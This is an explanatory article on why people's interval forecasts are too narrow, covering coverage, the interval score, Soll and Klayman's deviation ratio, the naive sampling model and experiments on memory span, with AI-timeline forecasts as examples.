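# Why interval forecasts are too narrow, and whether more reference cases widen them

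## Interval forecasts and how their accuracy is measured

An interval forecast gives a lower and an upper bound for an unknown quantity, and a probability that the true value lies between them. Companies use them to plan production, economists use them for inflation, and researchers now collect them on when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach particular capabilities. Psychologists have tested people's intervals for decades, mostly with general-knowledge questions, and have usually found them too narrow. When people say they are 90% sure of a range, it contains the true value far less than 90% of the time.

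A typical AI example comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the tournament's superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-run predictions) expected "advanced AI" in 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. To count as advanced AI, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as an AI, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play.

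The bounds of that interval are fractiles. A fractile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies, and the forecasters supplied the 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 fractiles. They therefore gave a 5% chance that such a system would appear before 2035 and a 5% chance that it would appear after 2120 or never. The remaining 90%, the chance that it would appear in the 85 years between, is the interval's stated level.

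The width of an interval forecast means little without its stated probability level. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, on condition that it arrives before 2100. These dates form a 50% interval, so the expert claimed only an even chance of being right. This makes the forecast less bold than its width suggests when 26 years is compared with the superforecasters' 85. On a normal curve, a 90% interval is about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% one, which would stretch the 26 years to just over 60. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a much narrower forecast. It extrapolates the trend in AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a system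 completes with a given success rate. Its 80% interval for when the horizon will reach one month is about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. The two papers forecast different milestones, so the widths need not agree.

A single outcome cannot show whether 90% was the right level, since a well-judged 90% interval should still miss one time in ten. Researchers therefore collect many intervals and measure coverage, or the hit rate, which is the share that contain the true value. A forecaster is well calibrated if coverage matches the stated level in the long run. Coverage is noisy in short runs. A perfectly calibrated person who gives 90% intervals for ten unrelated quantities will capture the true value in seven or fewer about 7% of the time, though in five or fewer only about once in 600 attempts. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, for example, describes asking readers for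 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, using 90% intervals for quantities.

### Overprecision and the usual finding

Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is accurate, and it is present when coverage falls below the stated level. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish it from two other kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking too well of one's own performance, and overplacement is thinking too well of one's rank. A student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her performance. If she believes she came top when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself.

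People can be overprecise without overestimating their scores or ranking themselves too high against others. Moore and Healy imagine a hundred students who are all at least 90% sure that they scored below five out of ten, when 20 of them scored above five. These students have a low opinion of their work but are too sure of that opinion. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores and rank themselves too low against others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overprecision is more persistent. In the experiments that Moore and Healy review, some ways of asking reduced it, but none reversed it.

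Coverage of 90% intervals falls far short of 90%. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, put typical coverage between 30% and 60%. Moore and Healy put it below 50%, but they rely on several of the same experiments, so their figure is hardly independent confirmation. McKenzie and colleagues also asked 135 students and information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 questions, and told the students to expect about four misses. Coverage was 41% on questions whose answers were percentages and 39% on questions about quantities.

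Many of the older experiments used questions that no participant could be expected to know much about, such as the gestation period of an Asian elephant. But professionals' intervals were also too narrow when the questions were about their own fields. McKenzie and colleagues cite work by Russo and Schoemaker in which 90% and 95% intervals from advertising, petroleum and money-management professionals contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time. Russo and Schoemaker also describe a leading American manufacturer that planned a new factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet the demand.

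A reference case, or analogue, is a past or known instance that a forecaster uses to estimate the value for a new one. The reference class is the group from which such cases come. Someone who estimates when AI will match human programmers by recalling how long chess and Go took has two reference cases. Their class could be board games, AI milestones in general, or every technology that ever replaced a human skill, and the two cases don't determine which one to use. The same difficulty arises in estimating the risk of an air crash, because an aircraft belongs to the class of all aircraft, to its own make and to its operator's fleet, and crash rates differ among them. The naive sampling model, one account of overprecision, holds that people recall a handful of cases and treat the spread of those cases as the spread of everything that could happen.

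### Width and error

Coverage depends on an interval's width, which is the upper bound minus the lower, and its error, which is the distance from its midpoint to the true value. An interval contains the true value exactly when the error is no more than half the width, so a forecaster can raise coverage either by giving wider intervals or by making better guesses.

Suppose two people estimate the dates of ten historical events and give a 90% interval for each. Ann's intervals all extend 10 years either side of her midpoints, which are off by 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 20 and 30 years. Five of the ten errors are within 10 years, so her coverage is 50%. Ben knows far less history. His errors are ten times as large, but his intervals extend 100 years either side, so his coverage is also 50%. By coverage alone the two are equally overprecise, but Ann's estimates are more useful because her intervals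 are 20 years wide and Ben's are 200.

Real forecasters can differ in this way. On the percentage questions in the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, people answering about their own field had 44% coverage and outsiders had 41%, a difference that chance could explain. But the insiders' intervals were clearly narrower, and their midpoints were closer to the truth. A researcher who recorded only hits would have concluded that knowing the subject made no difference.

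The midpoint stands in here for the forecaster's best guess. McKenzie and colleagues think it is a good substitute in general, but say it may fail near a natural boundary such as zero, where intervals can become lopsided. Forecasts of future dates have such a boundary at the present day. The superforecasters' median of 2060 is 25 years after their lower bound and 60 years before their upper one, so the midpoint of the interval is more than 17 years later than the median. For dates like these, it makes more sense to measure error from the median if the forecaster has given one.

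### Charging for width and for misses

A forecaster can achieve the right coverage without knowing anything about the subject. An interval from the year 1000 to the year 3000 will contain the date of almost any event people ask about. A forecaster could therefore look perfectly calibrated at the 90% level by giving nine intervals like that and one so narrow that it was bound to miss.

McKenzie and colleagues give the example of two estimates of a house's selling price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $500,000, both are right, but only the narrow one helps a buyer decide what to bid. They add that many people would probably still prefer the narrow interval if the house sold for $525,000, just outside it.

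The interval score makes that preference exact. Write *l* and *u* for the lower and upper bounds, and α for one minus the stated level, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Let *d* be the distance from the true value to the nearest bound if the truth lies outside the interval, and zero if it lies inside. Then

$$\text{score} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

and lower scores are better. This compact form appears in *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024), which also uses the name Winkler score. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) describes the formula as two penalties, one for the width of the interval and one for the size of a miss. At the 90% level the multiplier on a miss is 20. At the 50% level it is only 4, since a forecaster who claims an even chance of being right should expect to miss often.

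For the two house-price estimates, treated as 90% intervals, the scores in thousands of dollars are as follows.

| Selling price | $480,000–$520,000 | $200,000–$800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 40 | 600 |
| $525,000 | 40 + 20 × 5 = 140 | 600 |
| $548,000 | 40 + 20 × 28 = 600 | 600 |
| $600,000 | 40 + 20 × 80 = 1,640 | 600 |

If the actual value is $525,000, the narrow estimate misses it but still scores far better than the wide one. The two score the same at $548,000, and above that the narrow estimate quickly becomes the worse of the two.

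The multiplier 2/α means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper bound by one year. The width penalty rises by one, and the miss penalty falls by 2/α if the truth lies above the new bound. Raising the bound therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of that is greater than α/2, which is 5% for a 90% interval. The best upper bound is thus the forecaster's 0.95 fractile, and by the same reasoning the best lower bound is the 0.05 fractile. Making the interval wider or narrower than this worsens the expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) recommends the interval score over simple coverage measures because it encourages intervals that are both narrow and well calibrated.

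The score is in the units of the question, so it makes no sense to average a score in dollars with one in years, and a single enormous miss can outweigh many good forecasts. It also needs finite bounds. A forecaster who puts more than a 5% chance on an AI milestone never arriving has no finite upper bound to score at the 90% level. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* leaves infinite intervals out of the average and reports their share separately. Experiments on human judgement mostly report coverage instead, and the better ones add width and error.

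### Random error and intervals that are too narrow on average

Coverage can also fall short when a forecaster has no tendency to set narrow intervals. Soll and Klayman (2004) illustrate this with someone estimating the year of Charles Darwin's birth, whose knowledge justifies an 80% interval from 1800 to 1840. Nobody can judge exactly where these bounds should be, so this person will sometimes set each bound five years too far in and sometimes five years too far out. The tighter interval, 1805 to 1835, has a 66% chance of containing the true year, and the looser one, 1795 to 1845, has an 89% chance. If the two errors are equally common, coverage averages between 77% and 78%, even though the average width is correct.

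The loss occurs because years near the middle of the range are more probable than years near its edges. Cutting five years off each end therefore lowers the interval's chance of containing the true year by 14 percentage points, while adding five years to each end raises it by only 9. Any random variation in width has this effect, and it would make a group of unbiased forecasters look slightly overprecise.

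Symmetrical errors in width cannot explain the usual results. If half of a person's 90% intervals are 50% too wide and the other half are 50% too narrow, coverage on a normal curve falls to 79%, well above the 30% to 60% found in experiments. For such errors to bring coverage down to about 50%, half of the intervals would have to shrink to a single point while the rest doubled in width.

To separate random wobble from a real tendency towards narrowness, Soll and Klayman compare two averages:

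$$\text{deviation ratio} = \frac{\text{expected deviation}}{\text{observed deviation}}$$

The expected deviation is the average distance between the forecaster's best guess and the truth if the stated intervals are right. On a normal curve, an 80% interval from 1800 to 1840 implies an expected deviation of about 12.5 years. The observed deviation is the actual average distance across the questions. If a forecaster keeps giving intervals of that width and the guesses are off by 25 years on average, the ratio of expected to observed deviation is 0.5, and the intervals are half as wide as they should be. Because the expected deviation is averaged across questions, intervals that are too wide offset those that are too narrow. Random variation in width therefore leaves the ratio near 1 even though it lowers coverage.

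Soll and Klayman found that variability in width contributes to low coverage, but the main cause is that intervals are systematically too narrow for the accuracy of the information they are based on. How much too narrow they were varied a lot with the subject and with how the question was asked. In the worst cases, the intervals were only about 40% as wide as good calibration required. If errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval narrowed that much would contain the truth about 49% of the time.

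## How a few remembered cases produce a narrow interval

People judge probabilities much better than they set intervals, even for the same quantity. They are often fairly realistic when asked questions such as how probable it is that Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants, but when asked for a range that is certain to contain Burma's population, they usually give one that is far too narrow. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) report in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that intervals given as 100% certain often contain only about 40% of the true values. Ignorance of Burma cannot by itself explain the difference, because a person knows equally little about the country when answering either question.

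They explain the difference with the naive sampling model, which Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) later set out in *The naïve intuitive statistician*.

### From a cue to a pair of bounds

Suppose someone who does not know Burma's population has to give a 50% interval for it. She starts by recalling a fact about Burma, for example that it is in Asia. Hansson and colleagues call this fact a cue. The cue defines a reference class, here all the Asian countries except Burma. She then recalls a few countries in the class whose populations she knows, say four with 10, 30, 50 and 90 million inhabitants (invented figures that fit the example in the paper). She uses those four numbers to set the bounds of her interval.

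A 50% interval runs from the 0.25 fractile to the 0.75 fractile, which can be calculated from four numbers in more than one way. Hansson and colleagues treat the lowest remembered value as the 0 fractile and the highest as the 1.0 fractile, assign evenly spaced fractiles to the values in between, and interpolate. With four cases, the 0.25 fractile lies three quarters of the way from the lowest value to the second lowest, and the 0.75 fractile lies a quarter of the way from the third lowest to the highest. For Burma, this gives an interval of 25 to 60 million.

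The same four countries give a 90% interval of 13 to 84 million and a 100% interval of 10 to 90 million. So even a person who claims to be certain gives an interval that stops at the populations of the smallest and largest countries she happened to think of.

She is naive only in treating her four Asian countries as if they represented all of Asia. Nothing in this process favours narrow intervals as such. She reads the fractiles of the four countries correctly, and she doesn't cling to a first guess or ignore evidence against it.

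The model depends on people recalling only a few cases, and the usual reason given is the limited capacity of short-term memory. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013), in *Naïve Point Estimation*, cite an estimate of four items, give or take two. They distinguish what a person has stored in long-term memory, which might be the revenues of a thousand companies, from the few items she can keep in mind while answering. On this view, experience adds to what she has stored but doesn't change how many items she can keep in mind. Researchers have tested this prediction by training people for different lengths of time and by measuring their memories.

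### Why the interval misses

Hansson and colleagues give four reasons why Burma's population may lie outside a person's interval, but the person's stated confidence level accounts for only one of them.

Some misses come from ordinary variation. Asian countries differ in size, so half of them would lie outside even a perfectly placed 50% interval. Someone who gives a 50% interval already expects these misses.

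She does not allow for the fact that the target, Burma, cannot be among the countries whose populations she recalls, since she would then know the answer. Even if she knew the population of every other country in a class of 40, her range would miss if Burma were the smallest or largest of the 40. The chance of that is 5% if she knows nothing else about Burma. Excluding the target makes little difference in a large class.

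The spread of the sample causes more trouble. A handful of cases seldom includes the extremes of the population, so the cases usually lie closer together than the population does. Hansson and colleagues assume that an interval from *n* cases is on average (*n* − 1)/*n* as wide as it should be, which is three quarters for four cases. On a normal curve, the middle half of the population lies within 0.67 standard deviations of the mean. Three quarters of that distance is 0.51 standard deviations, so the person's 50% interval covers only 39% of the population.

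The factor is an approximation because Lindskog and colleagues state the correction of *n*/(*n* − 1) for the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and not for an interval's width. With the interpolation rule described above, four draws from a normal curve give 50% intervals that average 71% of the right width. A correctly centered interval of that width would hold 37% of the population, so the approximation does little harm.

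However, the interval is usually too high or too low, because the mean of four randomly chosen cases has a standard error of half a population standard deviation. A misplaced interval loses more values on one side than it gains on the other, since values are concentrated in the middle of the distribution. When Hansson and colleagues also included this error, coverage in their simulations was 34%.

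A short calculation gives almost the same answer. The difference between the mean of four cases and a new case has a standard deviation √(1 + 1/4), or 1.12, times that of the population. An interval that extends 0.51 population standard deviations either side of the sample mean therefore extends only 0.45 standard deviations of that difference, and contains the new case about 35% of the time. About 11 of the 16 percentage points between the 50% claimed and the 34% achieved come from the small spread, and about 5 from the misplacement.

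### Why the same memories give a better probability

Now suppose a second person has to evaluate an interval instead of producing one, by judging how likely it is that Burma's population lies between 25 and 60 million. Under the model, she also recalls a few Asian countries and counts how many have populations in that range. In Hansson and colleagues' example, one country out of four does, so she answers 25%. A third person who thought of four other countries might find two in the range and answer 50%.

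These answers are crude, since four cases allow only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. But if people recall countries at random, the answers are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, however few countries each person recalls. Each recalled country has the same chance of falling inside the given interval as an unknown country, apart from the small effect of excluding the target, so the expected share inside equals that chance. Some people will answer too high and others too low, and the errors cancel over many judgements.

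The person who produced the interval also has half of her cases inside it, but only because she set the bounds to contain half of whichever four countries she recalled. She therefore can't use that count to estimate how often the interval will contain a country she has not thought of. If she recalled four new countries and counted those instead, her answers would average about 34%, which is the interval's real coverage. If she recalled the same four, her answer would be 50% again.

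The difference between producing and evaluating intervals shrinks as people remember more cases. With an unlimited sample, the remembered cases have the same fractiles as the population, so an interval that holds half of the cases also holds half of the population. The difference is thus a small-sample effect, which is why Hansson and colleagues used it to test the model.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) keeps this mechanism in a more general model of judgement. People sample possible answers to the question, such as possible numbers of dots in a picture they saw briefly, instead of recalling similar objects as in the older model. They still take intervals from the fractiles of a small sample, and still judge the probability of a given interval by counting the sampled answers that fall inside it. As in the older model, the intervals they produce are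 too narrow, but the probabilities they give are about right.

### The simulation and the experiment

Hansson and colleagues first tested the mechanism in a computer simulation using the populations of the 188 countries in a United Nations database. In each run, the program picked a target country at random, took its continent as the cue, and drew between three and seven other countries from the same continent. It then calculated 50%, 75% and 100% intervals from their populations and checked whether the target's population lay inside each one. To imitate evaluation, it drew a fresh sample of the same size and recorded the share that fell within each interval. They averaged the results over 2 million runs.

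With three cases, the "100%" intervals contained the target only about half the time. With larger samples they contained it more often, but still well under 100% of the time. The evaluated probabilities stayed close to the true coverage, except for the 100% intervals, where they were somewhat too high.

This remaining error comes from excluding the target. A country that had set one of the bounds could turn up again in the fresh sample and count as a hit, but the target could never have set a bound. The effect is smaller in larger classes. On a continent of 12 countries, the range of three cases contains the target 50% of the time, but it contains 64% of the other countries on average. In a class of 40, it contains 54% of the other countries on average.

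Forty undergraduates then did the same two tasks. Twenty produced intervals for countries that the computer picked at random, 40 at each of the three levels. The other 20 each evaluated one producer's 120 intervals, rating the probability that the population lay inside each one from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Afterwards the evaluators produced their own intervals for the same countries.

The producers were clearly more overconfident than the evaluators, and a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. When the evaluators switched to producing, they became about as overconfident as the first group. The task therefore caused the difference, not the groups' knowledge or temperament. Producers also gave wider intervals when the stated confidence level was higher, so they were not ignoring it. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two more experiments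 in which having people evaluate intervals almost eliminated the overconfidence.

The simulation had predicted almost no overconfidence among evaluators, but the probabilities that the students gave were on average about 10 percentage points higher than the share of intervals that contained the true population. Hansson and colleagues suggest that different people recall some of the same countries. If everyone thinks of China, India and Japan when they think of Asia, an evaluator will partly be counting the same countries that were used to set the bounds, and her count will be too high. If the recalled countries overlapped completely, evaluators would be as overconfident as people who produce intervals. This explanation is plausible, but the students reported only intervals and probabilities, not the countries they had in mind. The experiment therefore confirmed the pattern that the model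 predicts, but it did not show that people reach their answers by recalling a few cases.

### How often the range of *n* cases contains the next one

Under the model, a 100% interval is the range of the remembered cases. A standard result in statistics gives its coverage, the probability that the range contains a new case, without simulation. The calculations that follow apply such results to the model and are not findings from experiments on people.

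Take *n* cases and one new case, all drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that no two are exactly equal. The *n* old cases divide the number line into *n* + 1 gaps, if the open stretches below the lowest case and above the highest count as gaps. As *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) explains, the new case is equally likely to fall into any of them. To see why, put all *n* + 1 cases in order of size. The new case came from the same distribution as the others, so it is as likely to be the smallest as the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It lies outside the range only if it is the smallest or the largest, and each of these has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). Therefore

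$$P(\text{the range contains the new case}) = 1 - \frac{2}{n+1} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

For three cases the formula gives 2/4, which matches the half that Hansson and colleagues found in their simulation. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) notes that results of this kind are exact for every continuous distribution, so the formula works as well for lopsided quantities like national populations as for normally distributed ones.

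A person who gives a 90% interval stays slightly inside the range of her remembered cases, so her interval contains the true value less often than the full range would. If the quantity is spread evenly between two limits, the interpolation rule gives coverage of exactly 0.9 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) for *n* cases. With three or four cases from a normal distribution, coverage is one or two percentage points higher.

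| Cases recalled | Coverage of their full range | Coverage of a "90%" interval read off them (even spread) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% |
| 7 | 75% | 67.5% |
| 9 | 80% | 72% |
| 19 | 90% | 81% |
| 39 | 95% | 85.5% |

An interval from the lowest remembered case to the highest reaches 90% coverage only with at least 19 cases, and 95% only with at least 39. With four cases, an interval that stays within that range can reach at most 60% coverage.

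Counting the gaps also gives the coverage of intervals between other pairs of cases. Zhu and colleagues describe a person who samples five values and uses the second and fourth as the bounds of a 60% interval. Only two of the six gaps lie between those bounds, so the interval will contain the true value a third of the time.

By these figures, using three to five cases would give 90% intervals a coverage of 45% to 60%, so the model can account for the upper half of the usual 30% to 60% with a plausible number of cases. Lower coverage implies fewer cases. The participants tested by McKenzie and colleagues achieved about 40%, which corresponds to fewer than three. So do the 100% intervals that contain only 40% of the true values, since two cases would give 33% and three would give 50%. Two or three cases is at the low end of the usual estimate of memory capacity, which is four, give or take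 two. Either people often use fewer cases than their memories can hold, or something else also makes their intervals miss, such as misremembered figures or a badly chosen class.

If cases follow a normal distribution, 90% intervals estimated from three of them are on average about 40% as wide as they should be, given how accurate their midpoints are. Intervals estimated from four cases are about half as wide as they should be. Soll and Klayman's worst results, at about 40%, therefore correspond to three remembered cases.

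These percentages are averages over many possible samples, and individual samples vary a great deal. Four countries might include one of the smallest and one of the largest in the class, so that their range covers nearly all of it, or they might all be about the same size. The range covers less than half of the class in about 31% of samples of four, and 90% or more in only about 5%. Someone who has recalled four countries cannot tell from the numbers alone which kind of sample she has.

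### How much wider the interval has to be

To reach 90% coverage with four cases, a forecaster has to go beyond the most extreme case she remembers. How far depends on the shape of the distribution. If it is normal, there is an exact answer:

$$\bar{x} \pm t \, s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

Here *x̄* is the mean of the cases, *s* is their standard deviation, calculated with division by *n* − 1, and *t* is a multiplier from Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. For a 90% interval, *t* is the 95th percentile of that distribution. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) traces the formula to a 1935 paper by Fisher. Proschan derived the same interval in 1953 and suggested the name "prediction interval".

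If the mean and standard deviation of the whole population were known, the 90% interval would be the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations. The plug-in method, also called the naive method, puts the sample's mean and standard deviation into that formula as if they were the population's. Tian and colleagues explain that its coverage is wrong because it doesn't account for the sampling error in those estimates.

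Fisher's formula allows for that error in two places. The square root accounts for error in the sample mean, and *t* accounts for error in estimating the population's spread from the sample. With four cases, *t* is 2.35 and the square root is 1.12. Their product is 2.63, which makes the interval 60% wider than the shortcut's. Most of the increase comes from *t*, because four cases give a poor estimate of the population's spread.

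The correction shrinks quickly as the number of cases grows. The interval has to be just over twice as wide as the shortcut's with three cases, 26% wider with seven, and about 8% wider with twenty. Someone who recalled twenty cases instead of four would therefore need to widen the interval much less to account for the small sample.

Even the shortcut does better than the method the naive sampling model assumes people use, which is to read the interval off the fractiles of the remembered cases. With four cases from a normal curve, the mean plus or minus 1.645 sample standard deviations contains the next case about 76% of the time, compared with about 56% for the fractile interval. The shortcut does better because it usually extends past the highest and lowest remembered cases, which the fractile interval never does. Much of the overprecision in the model therefore comes from treating the remembered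 extremes as the limits of what is possible.

When the correction is applied to Burma, using countries with populations of 10, 30, 50 and 90 million, the formula gives a 90% interval from −45 to 135 million. Populations can't be negative and a few are enormous, so it is more sensible to assume that their logarithms follow a normal curve. The same four countries can therefore give three very different intervals.

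| Method | 90% interval for Burma |
|---|---|
| Fractiles of the four remembered cases | 13 to 84 million |
| Normal curve for the logarithms, uncorrected | 7 to 158 million |
| Normal curve for the logarithms, corrected | 3 to 397 million |

Hardly anyone would give the last of these intervals, although it is about right for a person who knows only that Burma is in Asia and can remember only four Asian populations, provided that the logarithms of the populations follow a normal curve. Most people know something more, for example that Burma is much smaller than India, and can reasonably give a narrower interval because of it. But that extra knowledge has to justify the narrowing, because four remembered populations can't.

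Zhu and colleagues use the proviso about the curve to explain why people don't correct their intervals. The correction depends on the form of the distribution, so no single rule for widening an interval works for every quantity. The usual statistical remedy for an unknown distribution is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the cases you already have. But resampling four remembered populations never yields one above the highest or below the lowest, and Zhu and colleagues point out that people in their model are essentially resampling already.

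People also can't learn the shape of a distribution from a few cases. Lindskog and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of four from a distribution with a single peak, from a flat one, and from one with most of its values near the two ends. They plotted how far each case lay from its sample's mean. The plots showed the three shapes correctly when the samples had 1,000 cases, but with samples of four, all three looked as if they had a single peak in the middle. Someone who recalls four cases from a distribution like the third would probably think extreme values are rare, when they are the most common.

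With more cases, the choice of shape can matter much less. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) works through an example with 19 whole numbers ranging from 10 to 22. Fisher's formula, which assumes a normal curve, gives a 95% interval from 10 to 23 for the twentieth number. The tutorial also applies a method that assumes only that the 20 numbers could equally well have come in any other order, and gets the same interval. In this example, the correction for sample size widens the interval by about 10%.

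Both the range formula and Fisher's formula assume that the cases are independent draws from the same population as the target. Remembered cases may not meet this condition. Large countries and countries in the news come to mind more easily, which would move the whole interval upwards. Remembered cases may also resemble each other because they come from one region or period, and they then carry less information than the same number of independent cases.

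A wrong reference class is worse than too few cases, because adding more cases from it does not help. The range of 39 independent draws from a population contains the next draw 95% of the time, but only if that draw comes from the same population. Someone who estimated how many people live in India from 39 European countries would be off by hundreds of millions.

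## Whether better memory or more knowledge widens the interval

The naive sampling model assumes that short-term memory limits how many cases people use. If so, people with a larger short-term memory should give wider intervals that contain the true value more often. Learning more cases should do little to improve people's intervals.

For a quantity whose values are spread evenly between two limits, an 80% interval taken directly from the remembered cases has 40% coverage with three cases, 48% with four, 53% with five and 57% with six. Each additional case in this range adds only four to eight percentage points, a difference that a study needs many participants to detect.

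### Training on invented companies

Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2004), in *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints*, tested whether cases stored in memory widen the interval. They invented incomes for 136 companies in five regions, so nobody could know the figures beforehand, and trained people on them with feedback. One group of 13 had 272 training trials and another group of 13 had 544. Both groups then gave a best guess and 50%, 80% and 100% intervals for the companies' incomes.

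The people with more training gave more correct best guesses, so they had learned more, but their intervals were no better calibrated. Both groups were overprecise. A simulation that built every interval from five companies fitted both groups best, so even after 544 trials people performed as if they were consulting only five. The formulas in the previous section show that five cases give a coverage of 67% for 100% intervals and about 53% for 80% intervals.

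With 13 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The model also does not explain why the two groups' intervals differed in width. Under the model, people who sample five companies from the same list should give equally wide intervals however long they have trained. Since coverage was about the same, the group with the wider intervals must also have made larger errors.

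The same three researchers later measured participants' memory as well, in *The role of short-term memory capacity and task experience for overconfidence* (2008). *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation* (Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler, 2016) describes the design. Participants again learned figures for fictitious companies, then gave a best guess and an 80% interval. The researchers treated a correct best guess as retrieved from long-term memory and a successful interval as inferred from the cases held in short-term memory. The memory test combined repeating digits with putting items in sequence.

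People who scored higher on the memory test were less overprecise, but the share of figures they had learned correctly made no difference. The model predicts both results. Hansson's 2007 doctoral thesis, *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals*, concludes that experience by itself does not eliminate overconfidence.

But the strongest predictor of overprecision in the 2008 study was the variance of the figures that each participant remembered correctly. Participants whose variance was below the median were almost twice as overprecise as the rest. This fits the idea that people treat the cases they remember as representative, so someone who remembers only middling companies will suppose that most companies are middling. It also suggests that which cases people have stored in memory can matter more than how many they can hold in mind. The study did not measure width explicitly,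 so it is unclear whether people with better memories gave wider intervals or just better-centred ones.

### A test with general knowledge

Kaesler and colleagues tested the claim about memory by asking 49 people for 80% intervals on 20 general-knowledge questions about geography, sport, big business and historical events. The participants also took a digit-span test, in which they heard lists of two to nine digits and wrote them down, and filled in a questionnaire about need for cognitive closure, the desire to have a question answered instead of remaining uncertain. People who score high on the questionnaire agree with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain".

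The 80% intervals contained the true value only about 30% of the time. People with longer digit spans did no better. In a regression that also included need for closure and a measure of general confidence, one more digit of span changed coverage by about a tenth of a percentage point, with a margin of error of about four points.

Four points is less than the model would predict if every extra digit brought one more case to mind. When 80% intervals contain the true value 30% of the time, the model implies that people recall between two and three cases, and going from two to three should add 13 points. The results therefore rule out a one-for-one link between digits and cases, but a weaker link is still possible because nobody knows how digits convert into cases. People can hold seven digits by rehearsing and grouping them, which may be much harder to do with the populations of seven countries.

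The findings on width support the model more than Kaesler and colleagues say. They report that the relationship between digit span and width was not significant and was opposite to the model's prediction. However, they ranked the intervals on each question by width, with 1 for the widest, so the correlation of −0.27 between digit span and rank means that people with longer spans tended to give wider intervals, as the model predicts. With 49 people, a correlation of that size is just short of significance, and the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to more than 0.5 in the model's favour.

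Need for closure had a significant correlation of 0.40 with the same ranks, so people who dislike open questions tended to give narrower intervals. But in a sample of 49, that is too close to the 0.27 for memory to show that need for closure matters and memory doesn't. The evidence that need for closure lowers coverage is weaker still, because the two were correlated on their own but the overall regression for coverage was not significant.

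A dislike of open questions could also narrow intervals by reducing the number of cases people recall. Kaesler and colleagues point out that people with a high need for closure may not search for enough information to make a credible estimate. If someone recalls two countries and stops because she wants to be done with the question, her interval will be narrow because her sample is small, as in the naive sampling model.

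Kaesler and colleagues suggest two reasons why they might have failed to repeat the 2008 result, one of which is that they used a different memory test. Repeating digits measures only how much a person can hold in memory, while the earlier test's sequencing task also required rearranging the material. This difference does little to defend the model, because the model's limit is on how many cases a person can hold, and digit span measures that more purely. Tests that involve rearranging material are also more closely related to general reasoning. In the 2016 data, people who did better on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, gave significantly wider intervals. The 2008 study may therefore have found that good reasoners are less overprecise, however many cases they recall.

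The other reason is prior knowledge, and here the reply is stronger. Everyone in the 2008 study learned about companies from the same training. On general-knowledge questions, one person may know the populations of only the mid-sized African countries, while another also knows those of Nigeria and the Seychelles. The spread of people's stored cases was the best predictor of overprecision in the 2008 study, so such differences could easily hide an effect of memory span. But real forecasters always differ in what they know, so Kaesler and colleagues question the model's practical use if memory span predicts overprecision only after everyone has studied the same material.

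Age provides a further test, because short-term memory declines as people get older, but the results are too mixed to support the model. Hansson reported in a 2007 thesis that overconfidence increased with age when people gave intervals but not when they judged probabilities. Juslin counts this among the model's successful predictions in *Man as a naive intuitive statistician*, a final report on research from 2007 to 2012. But in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, Prims and Moore (2017) found that certainty rose with age most clearly when people gave probabilities, and not at all when they gave confidence intervals. In the study by Kaesler and colleagues, older participants gave narrower intervals than younger ones, but their intervals contained the correct answer almost as often.

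### How many cases people use

Coverage indicates only indirectly how many cases a judgement is based on, so researchers have also tried to estimate that number in other ways.

One way to estimate how many instances people recall is to measure how much their judgements vary. Suppose someone judges a probability by recalling instances at random and counting how many fit. If the true share is 50% and she recalls four instances each time, her answers will have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With ten instances it will be 16 points, and with a hundred only 5. Variation between judgements therefore reveals the sample size, if the rest of the model is right. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* applies this method to two established models of probability judgement and estimates fewer than ten instances with both.

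Lindskog and colleagues studied best guesses in four experiments, in which people learned sets of values and then estimated values for new items. A model in which people draw a small sample from memory when they are asked a question predicted the estimates better than one in which they have already formed a picture of the whole distribution. People sometimes guessed values even though the researchers' probing showed that they clearly knew those values were the least likely. Someone consulting a complete picture would be unlikely to do this, but someone averaging a few remembered values might, because when most values are either very low or very high, the average of a few often lands in the middle, where there are few or none.

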